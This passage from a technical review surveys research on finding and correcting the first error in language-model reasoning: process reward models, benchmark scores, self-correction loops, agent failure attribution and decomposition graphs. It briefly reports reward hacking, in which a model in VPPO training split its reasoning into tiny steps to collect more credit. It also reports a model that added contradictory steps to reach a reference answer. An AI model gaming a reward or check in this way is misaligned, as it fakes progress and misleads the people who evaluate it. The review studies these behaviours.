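Prefixes that look wrong get more weight, but every prefix gets some. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 and $\alpha = 1$, the result is 0.71, between the ordinary average of 0.60 and the maximum of 0.90. A smaller $\alpha$ brings the result closer to the maximum.

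A correct answer can follow from wrong steps, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge, so the outcome is a noisy label for the trace. In a separate test, they derived each trace's label from PRM800K's human step labels instead. A model trained on these trace labels, without being shown which step was wrong, performed nearly as well as one trained on the step labels. If this holds more widely, noise in outcome labels is a bigger obstacle than not knowing which steps are wrong.

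### Scoring models that recover

Continuation-based labels work badly for models that correct themselves, and prefix labels that can never return to 0 don't describe such models well. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, drop the rule that a wrong prefix stays wrong. They call a prefix valid if it contains no unresolved error. For each step, their model estimates a break probability $a_t$, that the step spoils a valid prefix, and a repair probability $b_t$, that it fixes an invalid one. The probability $g_t$ that the prefix is valid is then

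$$g_t = (1-a_t)\,g_{t-1} + b_t\,(1-g_{t-1}), \qquad g_0 = 1.$$

This is the recovery equation of Dziri and colleagues, except that the two rates vary by step and a network estimates them from the text. In a trace where step 1 is probably correct ($a = 0.05$), step 2 is probably a mistake ($a = 0.9$, $b = 0.1$) and step 3 probably corrects it ($a = 0.05$, $b = 0.8$), the probability of a valid prefix is 95% after step 1, 10% after step 2 and about 82% after step 3. A reader can see where the error occurred and that the model later corrected it.

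Gan and colleagues trained their model on a fifth of PRM800K and a larger set of solutions labelled only by outcome. Fixing the repair probability at zero lowered its score for finding first errors from 65.8 to 64.5. The drop was larger, at 3.3 points, when the model had to choose which unfinished solutions to pursue. That makes sense because a later repair can make a solution worth finishing without changing where its first error is.

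PRM800K's labels contain few examples of repair because the annotators stopped at the first error. The model therefore had to learn about repair mostly from outcomes. The test of whether its repair scores are meaningful used about 10,000 pairs of steps labelled by another language model.

### A language model as judge

A general language model can also act as the judge, with no special training. Usually it receives the problem and the solution and writes a verdict. Gadetsky and colleagues instead read the verdict from the model's probabilities. For each step that could be the first wrong one, they insert a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after that step, then look up the probability the model assigns to those signs. They also test a plus sign after every step, which means no step is wrong, so a three-step trace has four candidates. The most probable candidate is the verdict.

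They found that the language model judges marked solutions better when it is given several together. They then trained a process reward model to choose error positions that score well in these joint judgments. The training uses no step labels or correct answers, so its only information about errors comes from the language model. The process reward model still found first errors better than the original judge did, by 13 points on olympiad problems and 8.5 points on grade-school ones.

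### Scores on ProcessBench

The usual test for these methods is *ProcessBench*, the collection of expert-marked solutions from Zheng and colleagues. A checker has to give the position of the earliest error or report that there is none. Its score combines its accuracy $a$ on faulty solutions with its accuracy $b$ on correct ones, using the harmonic mean:

$$F = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A checker that finds the right step in 60% of faulty solutions and clears 90% of correct ones scores 72%, slightly below the ordinary average of 75%. The difference grows when the two accuracies are far apart. A checker that approves everything averages 50% but scores 0. A model that Pisano and Navigli trained on Math-Shepherd's labels came close to this. On the hardest set of problems, it cleared 96.7% of the correct solutions but located only 4.0% of the errors, for a score of 7.6.

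The table shows average scores over the four problem sets, from papers published in 2026.

| Process reward model | Source of training labels | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, with planning data | Continuations and a judge; planning rules | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Continuations and a judge | 73.5 |
| Gan and colleagues (4 billion parameters) | People, for some steps; final answers | 65.8 |
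| Pisano and Navigli (7 billion), with planning data | People; planning rules | 62.9 |
| Pisano and Navigli (7 billion) | People | 60.6 |
| Gadetsky and colleagues (14 billion) | None | 48 |
| Jia and colleagues (7 billion) | Final answers | 40.2 |
| Pisano and Navigli (7 billion) | Continuations | 30.4 |

The rows differ in base model and training problems, so small gaps mean little. The cleanest comparison is between the two models that Pisano and Navigli trained from the same base without planning data. The model trained with human labels scored 60.6, and the one trained with labels from sampled continuations scored 30.4. The second score is likely lower because a wrong step looks acceptable when continuations recover from it.

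Human labels are not essential, however. The strongest model in the table learned from a large private dataset in which a language model double-checked the labels from sampled continuations. Using both methods can catch mistakes that either would miss alone.

The table also understates what is possible, because it covers only process reward models. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues already measured a score of 87.9 for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that was simply told to find the earliest error. Process reward models are attractive mainly because they are small and fast.

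Process reward models are often evaluated on a different task, picking the best of several complete solutions, which is a poor measure of how well they find errors. When Gadetsky and colleagues had these models choose among eight solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B picked a correct one 60.6% of the time, and an older model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels did so 60.4% of the time. On *ProcessBench*, the same two models score 73.5 and 31.5, respectively.

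Results outside mathematics are much weaker. On MR-Ben, a collection of marked solutions from several subjects, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 55.5 in mathematics but 22.8 in biology and 19.0 in logic. The best average Pisano and Navigli report for the non-mathematical subjects is 35.7.

### Finding errors with the solution at hand

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested whether a worked solution helps language models find the first error in a student's work. In one problem, a space station has three identical cylinders and 72 rooms in total. Each cylinder has 12 bedrooms, 7 bathrooms and an unknown number of kitchens, and the question asks for the number of kitchens on the whole station.

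The reference solution divides 72 by 3, subtracts 19 to get 5 kitchens per cylinder, and multiplies by 3 to get 15. The student writes $3(19 + x) = 72$, correctly finds $x = 5$, and concludes that the station has 5 kitchens. The mistake is in the student's sixth step, but the reference has only three steps and doesn't use $x$, so the two solutions are hard to compare line by line.

Srivatsa and colleagues therefore added an intermediate task in which the model uses the reference to rewrite the student's solution, keeping the student's method and changing only what is wrong. In the example, the corrected version keeps the equation and ends with $3x = 15$. The model then compares the two versions. The table shows how often each model found the exact step where the first error occurs in faulty solutions from PRM800K, where random guessing succeeds 9.5% of the time.

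| Model | Faulty solution only | With reference solution | With corrected solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

The low scores without a reference agree with earlier findings by Tyen and colleagues. The reference helped, but GPT-4o still missed the first error more often than it found it. On a second set, with easier grade-school problems, GPT-4o's score rose from 54.5% without a reference to 63.6% with the reference and 64.6% with the corrected version.

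In one example of a failed correction, Qwen2.5-72B-Math left the student's faulty equation nearly unchanged and then added contradictory steps until it reached the reference answer, even though it could solve the same problem correctly from scratch. More generally, whether a model could solve a problem was only weakly related to whether it could find the error in someone else's attempt.

When a student had misunderstood the question, the models tended to place the error too late, presumably because the calculations after a misreading can all be valid. They tended to place errors involving missing or extra quantities slightly too early.

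The paper's title claims more than its results support today. None of the six models tested was a reasoning model, and o1-mini's score on *ProcessBench* suggests that reasoning models do much better. The "students" in PRM800K are also a version of GPT-4, so the results on that set are weak evidence about children's mistakes. The benefit of comparing a solution with a minimally corrected version is more likely to last, because it doesn't depend on a particular model's weaknesses.

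### When the steps are actions

An agent is a language model that acts, for example by running code, searching the web or sending messages to other agents. Its trace is a log of actions and messages. A wrong action can change the conditions for every later action.

Planning puzzles are a simple case because a program can judge every action exactly. Pisano and Navigli generated about a million labelled steps from puzzles such as stacking blocks and delivering goods. An action scores 0 if it is impossible in the current situation, 0.25 if it makes the goal unreachable, 0.5 if the agent will have to undo it, 0.75 if it is merely inefficient, and 1 if it belongs to a shortest plan. Unlike a label of right or wrong, this scale distinguishes recoverable mistakes from unrecoverable ones.

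Skill at finding errors in mathematics did not carry over to these puzzles. On a puzzle about moving between rooms, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B located 9.5% of the first errors before it was trained on the other puzzles and 83.1% afterward. However, the puzzles have fixed rules and their steps follow templates, while an agent's log can contain much more varied content, such as web pages and arguments between agents.

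*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of annotated failures from real logs of 127 multi-agent systems. The task is to find the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. A mistake that the agents later repair does not count, even if it comes first. The best methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

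The paper compared three ways of using a language model as judge. The judge can read the whole log at once, go through it step by step until it finds the error, or repeatedly decide which half of the remaining log contains it. Halving takes few calls, but one wrong decision near the start rules out the step with the error.

*Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) brings the judge's task closer to the definition of a decisive error. The judge has to propose a cause for the failure, describe the smallest correction, and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. On logs from automatically built systems, this raised the share of decisive steps found from 16.7% to 47.5%. On logs from systems designed by people, the share rose from 12.1% to 29.3%, but there are only 58 such logs, so the gain is ten logs. The judge's prediction is also untested, since nobody reruns the agents with the correction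 in place.

*AgenTracer* (2025) creates training data by rerunning agents. It replaces actions in failed runs to see which change leads to success, and it inserts faults into successful runs, so the position of the error is known. A model with eight billion parameters trained on this data outperformed much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, by up to 18% on Who&When. Inserted faults may be easier to recognise than agents' own mistakes, but the test logs contained only real failures.

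## Does finding the wrong step help to correct the answer?

Finding the wrong step can help correct an answer, but the model also has to detect that the answer is wrong and write a better continuation from that step. In the *Metropolis* example, it must detect that "Germany" is wrong, trace the mistake to "Berlin", and then produce "Vienna". A model that consistently gives Berlin as Lang's birthplace will write "Berlin" again, even if someone points to that exact step.

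Weakness in any of the three abilities limits the result. If a model flags 70% of its wrong answers, finds the first error in 60% of those, and repairs half of the traces it restarts from the right place, it fixes 21% of its wrong answers, plus any it repairs by luck. It may also flag some of its right answers and replace them with wrong ones.

### When someone supplies the location

Early attempts at self-correction asked a model to review and revise its work in one step, which often turned correct answers into incorrect ones. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, separated finding a mistake from correcting it. They collected 2,186 chains of thought from Google's PaLM 2 and marked the first logical error in each. The models they tested struggled to find these errors, even in clear-cut cases. But when the researchers gave a model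 the error's true position and had it backtrack to that point, performance improved across five reasoning tasks. They also trained a small classifier on errors from other tasks, and it found mistakes better than a prompted large model.

Reasoning models such as o1-mini have much less trouble finding errors. It may not be very surprising that models can correct an error once they know where it is. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* that continuing from a correct prefix takes only the abilities the model needed to attempt the problem. They wanted to know whether a model can find where to restart in its own reasoning.

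### Reasoning one thought at a time

Their method, Thought-ICS (short for iterative correction sampling), makes the boundaries between steps explicit while the model is reasoning. It needs no extra training:

1. **Generate.** The prompt asks for only the next step, described as "one observation, calculation, or deduction". The model ends the step with a marker. A program adds the step to the prompt and asks for another, until the model gives an answer.
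2. **Verify.** Either an oracle compares the answer with the reference answer, or the model judges its own work.
3. **Locate.** If the verdict is "wrong", the model reads its steps as a numbered list and gives the number of the first wrong one, or 0 if it finds none.
4. **Resample.** The program deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from the steps that remain.

The cycle repeats until the answer passes, the model finds no error, or the rounds run out.

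In one example, a third of the particles with a Lorentz factor of 20 (a measure of speed) survive the trip to a detector, and the task is to find the factor that would let two thirds survive. The model set up an inequality backwards in step 6 and concluded in step 10 that the answer was about 40. It first identified step 10 as the error, restarted from step 9, and got the same wrong answer because the backwards inequality was still in the text. On the next round it identified step 6 as the error and restarted from step 5. This time it used the law of exponential decay and got $20 \ln 3 / \ln 1.5 \approx 54$, which is correct.

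Samanta and colleagues tested eight open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and common sense. For comparison, they ran the same cycle on ordinary chain of thought, where the model had to quote the passage containing the error and the program cut the text at the quotation.

When the reasoning was divided into separate thoughts, the text before the model's chosen restart point was free of errors in 60% to 80% of cases, compared with 30% to 45% for free-form text. In free-form text, the models tended to pick a passage after the real mistake. Part of the difference may arise because models often failed to quote their own words exactly. Only about a third of the free-form cases gave usable positions for both the model and the reference.

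The reference also came from models rather than human annotators. Three stronger models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini) each marked the first error. All three chose the same step in 51% of cases and were within one step of each other in 74%. When they disagreed, the researchers used the earliest of the three positions, which makes it harder for a restart point to count as clean. A model could still score well by always choosing step 1, since an empty prefix contains no errors, but the larger models' choices clustered around the reference position instead.

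Models were two to four times as likely to reach the right answer when they continued from an error-free prefix as when they continued from one that still contained an error. The absolute difference was only about five percentage points per attempt, so most attempts from an error-free prefix still failed. The difference may overstate the effect of removing the error, because the prefixes were not assigned at random and a model may find its errors more easily on problems it is better able to solve.

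### How much of the gain is correction?

The table averages the paper's results over the eight models and the five benchmarks for which it gives full figures. Both forms of correction used an oracle.

| Method | Right answers |
| --- | --- |
| Chain of thought, first attempt | 41% |
| Chain of thought, majority vote over ten attempts | 48% |
| Chain of thought, with correction | 50% |
| One thought at a time, first attempt | 49% |
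| One thought at a time, with correction | 67% |

The full method gains 26.8 points over a single chain of thought. About 8 of those points come from generating one thought at a time, before any correction. Samanta and colleagues suggest that this format helps models organise their reasoning. Length could also explain part of this early gain, since they limited free-form solutions to 2,048 tokens but allowed up to 100 separate thoughts of up to 500 tokens each. The format helped most on the hardest mathematics problems, where a long solution matters most.

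The other 19 points come from correction, but the oracle contributes to them too. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, the smallest model rose from 20% to 63%. Its first score was below the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably didn't work out the science by examining its mistakes. With four options and an oracle that rejects wrong answers, guessing succeeds within ten tries 94% of the time. On AIME problems, which aren't multiple-choice, the same model rose only from 7% to 12%.

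A fairer baseline would sample ten complete solutions and let the oracle accept any correct one. The majority vote in the table had no oracle. The free-form version had one, but on problems that took more than one round it averaged 4.3 rounds, compared with 8.5 for Thought-ICS. The paper acknowledges that such methods might succeed because of structured resampling rather than genuine self-correction.

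In one of its own examples, the correction succeeds although the diagnosis is wrong. In a table tennis tournament where everyone plays everyone once, there are twice as many right-handers as left-handers, and left-handers win 40% more games. The question is how many games there were. The model answered 276, which implies 8 left-handers and 161 wins for them. It then wrongly diagnosed its first step as confusing games won with games played. Those totals are equal, since every game has one winner, and the equations were right. The actual mistake was overlooking that 8 left-handers can win at most 156 games, 28 among themselves and 128 against the 16 right-handers. After restarting from scratch, the model tried 3 left-handers instead of 8 and got 36, the correct answer. The new solution never rules out 276, so this is another right answer from incomplete reasoning, and an oracle that checks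 only the answer will accept it.

### Without an oracle

An oracle protects every right answer, because the cycle ends as soon as it sees one. A model that checks its own work can reject a right answer, "find" an error in sound reasoning, and write something worse. Samanta and colleagues tried a single self-check and three ways of combining nine checks:

| The model revises if | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers left alone | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
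| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A single check objects | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine checks objects | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Most of nine object | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine object | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

The last two columns have different denominators, so the effect on accuracy depends on how accurate the model was before the check. If 500 of its 1,000 answers were right, a single check makes about 55 of them wrong and corrects 31 of the 500 wrong ones. Accuracy stays the same only if about 36% of the answers were right at the start. Stricter or looser checks change the balance between missed errors and false alarms, but the share of right answers the model spoils is still larger than the share of wrong answers it corrects.

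The model also recognises right answers less reliably in later rounds. Selection probably explains part of this decline. A right answer reaches the fourth round only if the model has already rejected earlier attempts at the same problem, so the later rounds contain the problems that it judges badly. Larger models were better at locating errors but no better at verifying answers.

The way a run ended was a useful warning that the model might have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. When the model finally accepted an answer, it had made 2.5% of the initially right answers wrong and corrected 6.4% of the initially wrong ones. When it flagged an answer but could not find an error in the steps, those figures were 51.3% and 2.0%. When it used up all its rounds, they were 77.4% and 5.4%. The researchers therefore added a safeguard that returns the model's first answer in the last two cases.

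They compared the result with two older methods that also work without an oracle. Self-Refine has the model criticise its solution and rewrite all of it. Chain-of-Verification has it write questions about its solution, answer them separately, and then rewrite. These averages cover all eight models and six benchmarks:

| Method | Before correction | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-Refine | 45.6% | 46.6% |
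| Chain-of-Verification | 45.6% | 46.3% |
| Thought-ICS | 52.2% | 51.5% |
| Thought-ICS with safeguard | 52.2% | 53.5% |

The paper measures every method's gain from the chain-of-thought score, and reports that Thought-ICS with the safeguard beats the older methods on every model except the smallest. But most of its lead exists before correction starts. Correction adds 1.3 points, hardly more than the 1.0 from Self-Refine. The safeguard turns a small loss into a small gain, and the two largest models gain nearly three points each. Frontier models might do better still, but the experiments didn't include any.

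### When a developer makes the repair

A developer can correct the program that produces the steps, instead of one answer at a time. The repair then also applies to future inputs with the same fault. This is the purpose of iterated decomposition, which Reppert and colleagues developed at Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit:

1. Start with a minimal split of the task.
2. Run it on inputs with gold answers.
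3. Score the results.
4. For the failures, inspect what each subtask received and returned.
5. Improve the subtask that failed, for example by splitting it further or giving it more context, and repeat.

For the fourth step, they built the Interactive Composition Explorer, a trace viewer that records the inputs, outputs and intermediate values of function calls in a Python program, including every prompt. A developer can follow the calls as a tree, or list all calls to one function side by side to see where it goes wrong.

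The placebo task shows the whole cycle of diagnosis and correction. The starting program ranked the paragraphs of a paper on a clinical trial, and a language model from 2022 answered from the top-ranked paragraph. Its answer about whether the trial used a placebo was correct in 71% of 48 cases, and its description of the placebo was correct in 25% of 20 cases.

All 14 misclassified trials had used a placebo. In each case, the search missed the paragraph that said so most clearly. In ten, the paragraph it chose contained no evidence of a placebo. In the other four, the paragraph mentioned a placebo, but the model did not conclude that the trial had used one. The program therefore needed to improve its search more than its reading of the paragraphs it found.

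The researchers based the repair on how they read such papers themselves. The new program checked whether each paragraph indicated a placebo, then combined the answers. Separately, it listed the patient groups in the trial and checked whether any of them received a placebo. Accuracy rose to 98%.

The trace viewer then showed that almost all of the improvement came from the paragraph answers. Whenever the other branch found a placebo group, it also inferred that the patients might have known which group they were in, so it classified the matter as unclear. The final score would not have shown that this half of the new program contributed almost nothing.

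Describing the placebo needed a different fix. The details were often scattered through the paper, so the revised program gave the model several relevant paragraphs instead of one. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65%.

A second task was to report how well the patients in each group had followed their treatment. The researchers first replaced the search result with the right passages, much as one overwrites a concept in a bottleneck model, and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose from 53% to 77%, so the search had caused just over half of the errors, and better search alone could not fix the rest.

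They then improved the search without using the gold passages. For each paragraph, they measured the probability that the model would write that the paragraph did not mention the answer, and kept the paragraphs with the lowest probabilities. This raised accuracy to 61%, and adding examples of expert answers raised it to 70%. However, an extra step that discarded redundant paragraphs lowered accuracy from 61% to 54%.

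### What the gains are measured against

| Task | Test set | Starting program | Refined program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describe the placebo | 20 trials | 25% | 65% |
| Report how well patients followed the treatment | 135 groups | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 questions | 38% | 69% |

The starting programs already split the task into search and answering, so these figures compare a careful decomposition with a crude one, not with end-to-end prediction. The closest test of end-to-end prediction was a version of the placebo task with the paper itself in the prompt, where the model described 30% of the placebos correctly. Much of the benefit of decomposition came from helping a 2022 model handle long papers, which is less of a problem for current models.

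Some simpler baselines also performed well. A short keyword search with no language model classified 94% of the trials correctly, compared with 98% for the refined program, although it described only 10% of the placebos. In the second task, the papers gave no information for 79 of the 135 groups, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would score 59%, better than the starting program and only 11 points below the refined one.

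The placebo result is based on 13 correct descriptions instead of 5. The error counts in Reppert and colleagues' diagnosis match those on the test sets, so the researchers seem to have analysed the test cases. If they did so before choosing the repairs, the reported gains are probably somewhat too high. The third task is the best evidence that the repairs generalise, because the researchers applied the method that had worked best on the second task to a new subject, with examples from that subject.

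### Training that spares the correct prefix

Training on problems with known answers provides an oracle, so noticing errors is no longer the obstacle. The usual approach is a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and training makes the ones with right answers more likely and the others less likely. GRPO gives every token in a solution the same credit, so a wrong last line also makes the correct lines before it less likely.

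In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the steps before the first error are often worth keeping. Among 3,000 wrong solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average that error came about a third of the way through. On 8 of 30 competition problems, the model failed all 32 attempts but could solve the problem by continuing from the correct part of a failed attempt. This result is weaker than it looks because they sampled 32 continuations from each correct part, so a problem with 32 failed attempts could get about a thousand further tries.

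Their method, VPPO, has a process reward model find the first error in each wrong solution. A right solution earns a credit of 1, the correct prefix of a wrong solution earns 0.5, and the rest earns 0. Training then subtracts the average credit for the group. Suppose one of four solutions is right, and each of the other three is correct for half its length:

| Part of the solution | Outcome only | VPPO |
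| --- | --- | --- |
| The right solution | +0.75 | +0.56 |
| Wrong solutions, before the first error | −0.25 | +0.06 |
| Wrong solutions, from the first error on | −0.25 | −0.44 |

(Both columns omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as VPPO does.) If all four solutions are wrong, outcome-only training gets no signal from the problem, while VPPO can still reward the good parts of the solutions differently from the bad.

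At first the model exploited this reward by splitting its reasoning into many tiny steps, so that more of the text came before the first error. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by not rewarding the last part of the prefix, usually a stretch as long as the question.

VPPO scored 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than GRPO on average across eight mathematics benchmarks, for three models with four or eight billion parameters. For example, Qwen3-4B scored 37.1% before training, 42.9% with GRPO and 44.8% with VPPO. Another method, which used the same kind of step scores directly as rewards, did worse than GRPO on all three models. A process reward model may therefore be more useful for finding the first error than for grading every step.

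### Training that restarts from the error

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) also turned their Thought-ICS method into a form of training, SRPO, which they describe in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*. The model locates the first error in one of its failed solutions and writes four new continuations from the step before it. Training compares the four continuations with each other and updates the model only on the new text, because all four share the same prefix. It also uses four ordinary solutions to the same problem. A related method, InT, replaces the faulty step with a single correction, but needs a human solution to do so.

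They prove that if the model could do better at only a fraction $p$ of the points it reaches, knowing exactly which points these are reduces the number of samples needed for each update by a factor of $1/p^2$, or 25 when $p = 0.2$. This result is idealised because a real model locates its errors imperfectly. The experiments therefore included a control, RRPO, which restarts from a randomly chosen step.

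These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-14B, after training on 400 olympiad problems:

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | Random restart | Located restart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olympiad mathematics | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.7% | 25.5% |
| StrategyQA | 71.4% | 69.5% | 69.6% | 74.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 65.8% | 66.1% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Materials science | 30.0% | 29.4% | 37.5% | 39.3% |
| Physics | 26.6% | 26.9% | 39.8% | 45.5% |

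SRPO had the best score on seven of the ten benchmarks for this model and on six of ten for OLMo-3-7B. Oddly, none of the methods in the table improved on the untrained model at olympiad mathematics, the only subject in the training data. The large gains came in other subjects, and random restarts also produced most of them. The physics scores varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. Locating the error seems to matter more for OLMo-3-7B, which scored 33.9% in physics with random restarts and 54.5% with restarts based on the located error.

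The comparison is clearer in programming. On 383 coding problems, SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times as fast as either GRPO or random restarts, and finished with higher pass rates. Training and testing used the same problems with different test cases, so this shows faster learning but not better performance on new problems.

About half of the model's restart points in that experiment left a prefix with no errors, judging by where Claude Opus 4.5 placed the first error. At least one of the four continuations was a correct program 28.7% of the time when the prefix had no errors, compared with 16.3% when it still contained the first error.

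## What if the decomposition itself is wrong?

A model can answer every subquestion correctly and still fail because it asked the wrong ones. For example, it might split the *Metropolis* question into "Who directed *Metropolis*?" and "In which country did Fritz Lang make the film?" Both subquestions are answered correctly, but the final answer, "Germany", is wrong. Checking one step at a time won't reveal this non-local error, so the split has to be checked as well as the steps.

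### Writing the split as a graph

The graph format of Liu and colleagues makes the split itself checkable. Its nodes are the steps, and its edges are the arrows between them. For the *Metropolis* question, a correct graph might look like this:

| Node | Subquestion | Answer | Evidence | Needs the answer from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Who directed *Metropolis*? | Fritz Lang | Paragraph 4 | – |
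| 2 | Where was he born? | Vienna | Paragraph 9 | Node 1 |
| 3 | In which country is that city? | Austria | Paragraph 2 | Node 2 |
| Final | The original question | Austria | – | Node 3 |

A model can omit a step, such as node 2. It can also connect steps wrongly, for example by making node 3 depend on node 1, or cite the wrong evidence, such as a paragraph about Lang's career in Berlin to support his birthplace. An edge should connect a step only to one that directly needs its answer, so an edge from node 1 to the final node would also be an error. The final answer depends on Lang's name only through his birthplace.

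### Removing the reference material in stages

To see which part of the graph a model gets wrong, Liu and colleagues used 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset with gold subquestions, answers, edges and evidence. They tested nine models in three settings, each with less gold material than the one before. In every setting, the models also received paragraphs, some of them irrelevant.

| Setting | Gold material the model receives | What the model supplies |
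| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Subquestions, answers and evidence | Edges |
| B | Subquestions | Answers, evidence and edges |
| C | None | The whole graph |

An automatic classifier then assigned each graph to one category. The table shows the most common fault for four of the models and the share of all graphs that had that fault.

| Model | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
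| Llama-3.1-70B | Shortcut edge, 19.2% | Wrong answer and evidence, 23.7% | Too few steps, 34.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Shortcut edge, 3.2% | Wrong answer and evidence, 30.2% | Steps connected wrongly, 19.5% |
| GPT-5 | Shortcut edge, 2.8% | Wrong answer and evidence, 24.2% | Steps connected wrongly, 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shortcut edge, 1.3% | Wrong answer and evidence, 18.6% | Wrong evidence, 18.7% |

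Strong models rarely get the edges wrong when everything else is given. When they also have to answer the subquestions, the main fault is in the answers and their evidence. In setting C, where they have to write the subquestions too, the most common fault for eight of the nine models was in the decomposition itself, which had too few steps or wrong connections.

Some of this shift is built into the test, since a model can't omit a step that someone has given it. Setting C also has no category specifically for wrong answers, so its categories can't show how often answers are still wrong there. The change from A to B is more informative because the models still had to supply the edges in setting B, and most models still did this well.

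A fault in the graph can also come from the prompt. In setting A, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B left out the edge to the final node in over 45% of their graphs because they copied the prompt's example of the output format, which had no such edge. When Liu and colleagues used an example with placeholder names and an edge to the final node, the share of disconnected graphs fell from 47.2% to 1.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 47.4% to 4.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

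### Longer questions and merging chains

Without any gold material, models recover fewer of the gold edges as questions get longer:

| Steps in the question | Questions | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-32B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1,252 | 0.780 | 0.820 | 0.920 |
| 3 | 760 | 0.480 | 0.638 | 0.882 |
| 4 | 405 | 0.340 | 0.478 | 0.814 |

An edge counts as recovered only if the model's graph has steps matching both of its ends, so one missing step can leave several edges unrecovered. On four-step questions, Llama-3.1-70B wrote about one step fewer on average than the gold graph contains, which probably explains much of its decline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote slightly more steps than the gold graph contains at every length.

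The shape of the graph matters as well as its size. Some three-step questions form a single chain, while in others two separate lookups feed the same later step. Llama-3.1-70B found about 72% of the gold steps in both kinds, but it connected them less accurately where lookups merged, recovering 0.370 of the edges compared with 0.517 for chains.

### Right answers in other words

Liu and colleagues score the answers in setting B by word overlap with the gold answer. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that are in the gold answer and the share of the gold answer's words that the model used. If the gold answer is "Vienna", the reply "He was born in Vienna" scores 0.33 because only one of its five words matches, and "The Austrian capital" scores 0 because none of its words match.

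This may distort one of Liu and colleagues' main findings, that connecting steps and answering them are separate abilities that don't improve together. GPT-5 connected the steps better than Llama-3.1-70B but scored lower for its answers (0.468 compared with 0.625). Among the Qwen3 models, the answer score fell from 0.504 to 0.419 between 8 and 32 billion parameters. But the number of graphs that their classifier judged completely correct rose from 543 to 793 between the same two Qwen3 models, and GPT-5 had more of them than Llama-3.1-70B (839 compared with 756). The larger models may have worded their answers differently from the annotators.

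*SciTaRC* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a test on questions about scientific tables, shows how large such effects can be. It scored the same answers by exact match and with a language model as judge. The judge marked 76.8% of answers correct for both GPT-5 and Grok-4.1-fast, while exact match gave them 22.1% and 2.7%. The judge agreed with human markers on over 95% of the answers in a sample, so the low exact-match scores mostly reflect wording. Exact match is harsher than word overlap, so the distortion in the MuSiQue scores is probably smaller.

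### Computing a confidence from the graph

Liu and colleagues use a graph to estimate how likely the final answer is to be right. They sample an answer to each node ten times. If a node needs an earlier answer, they repeat the sampling for each earlier answer the model gave. They then add up the probabilities of all the paths that lead to the same final answer.

Take a shorter version of the *Metropolis* graph, with one step for the director and one for his country of birth. In ten samples, the model names Fritz Lang eight times and F. W. Murnau, another German director of the period, twice. Given Lang, it answers "Austria" nine times in ten. Given Murnau, it answers "Austria" three times in ten, perhaps because the paragraphs also discuss Lang. The confidence in "Austria" is then

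$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78.$$

In general, if $a_i$ is the answer at node $i$ and $a_{\text{pa}(i)}$ are the answers that feed it, the confidence in a final answer $y$ is

$$\hat p(y) = \sum_{\text{paths to } y}\ \prod_i \hat p\big(a_i \mid a_{\text{pa}(i)}\big),$$

where each $\hat p$ is a share of the ten samples.

Liu and colleagues compared this with simpler methods, using Llama-3.1-70B and the gold graphs. The table gives two measures of confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

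| Method | Exactly right answers | AUROC | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten answers without reasoning | 46.2% | 0.718 | 0.325 |
| One chain of thought, with a stated confidence | 48.7% | 0.686 | 0.271 |
| Ten chains of thought | 57.2% | 0.766 | 0.161 |
| Ten answers with the gold graph in the prompt | 56.2% | 0.764 | 0.238 |
| Computation over the gold graph | 56.8% | 0.795 | 0.206 |

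For the methods that sample ten times, the confidence is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Computing over the graph improved the ranking of answers over ordinary chains of thought, from 0.766 to 0.795, but its confidences were less well calibrated. Putting the graph in the prompt didn't improve the ranking.

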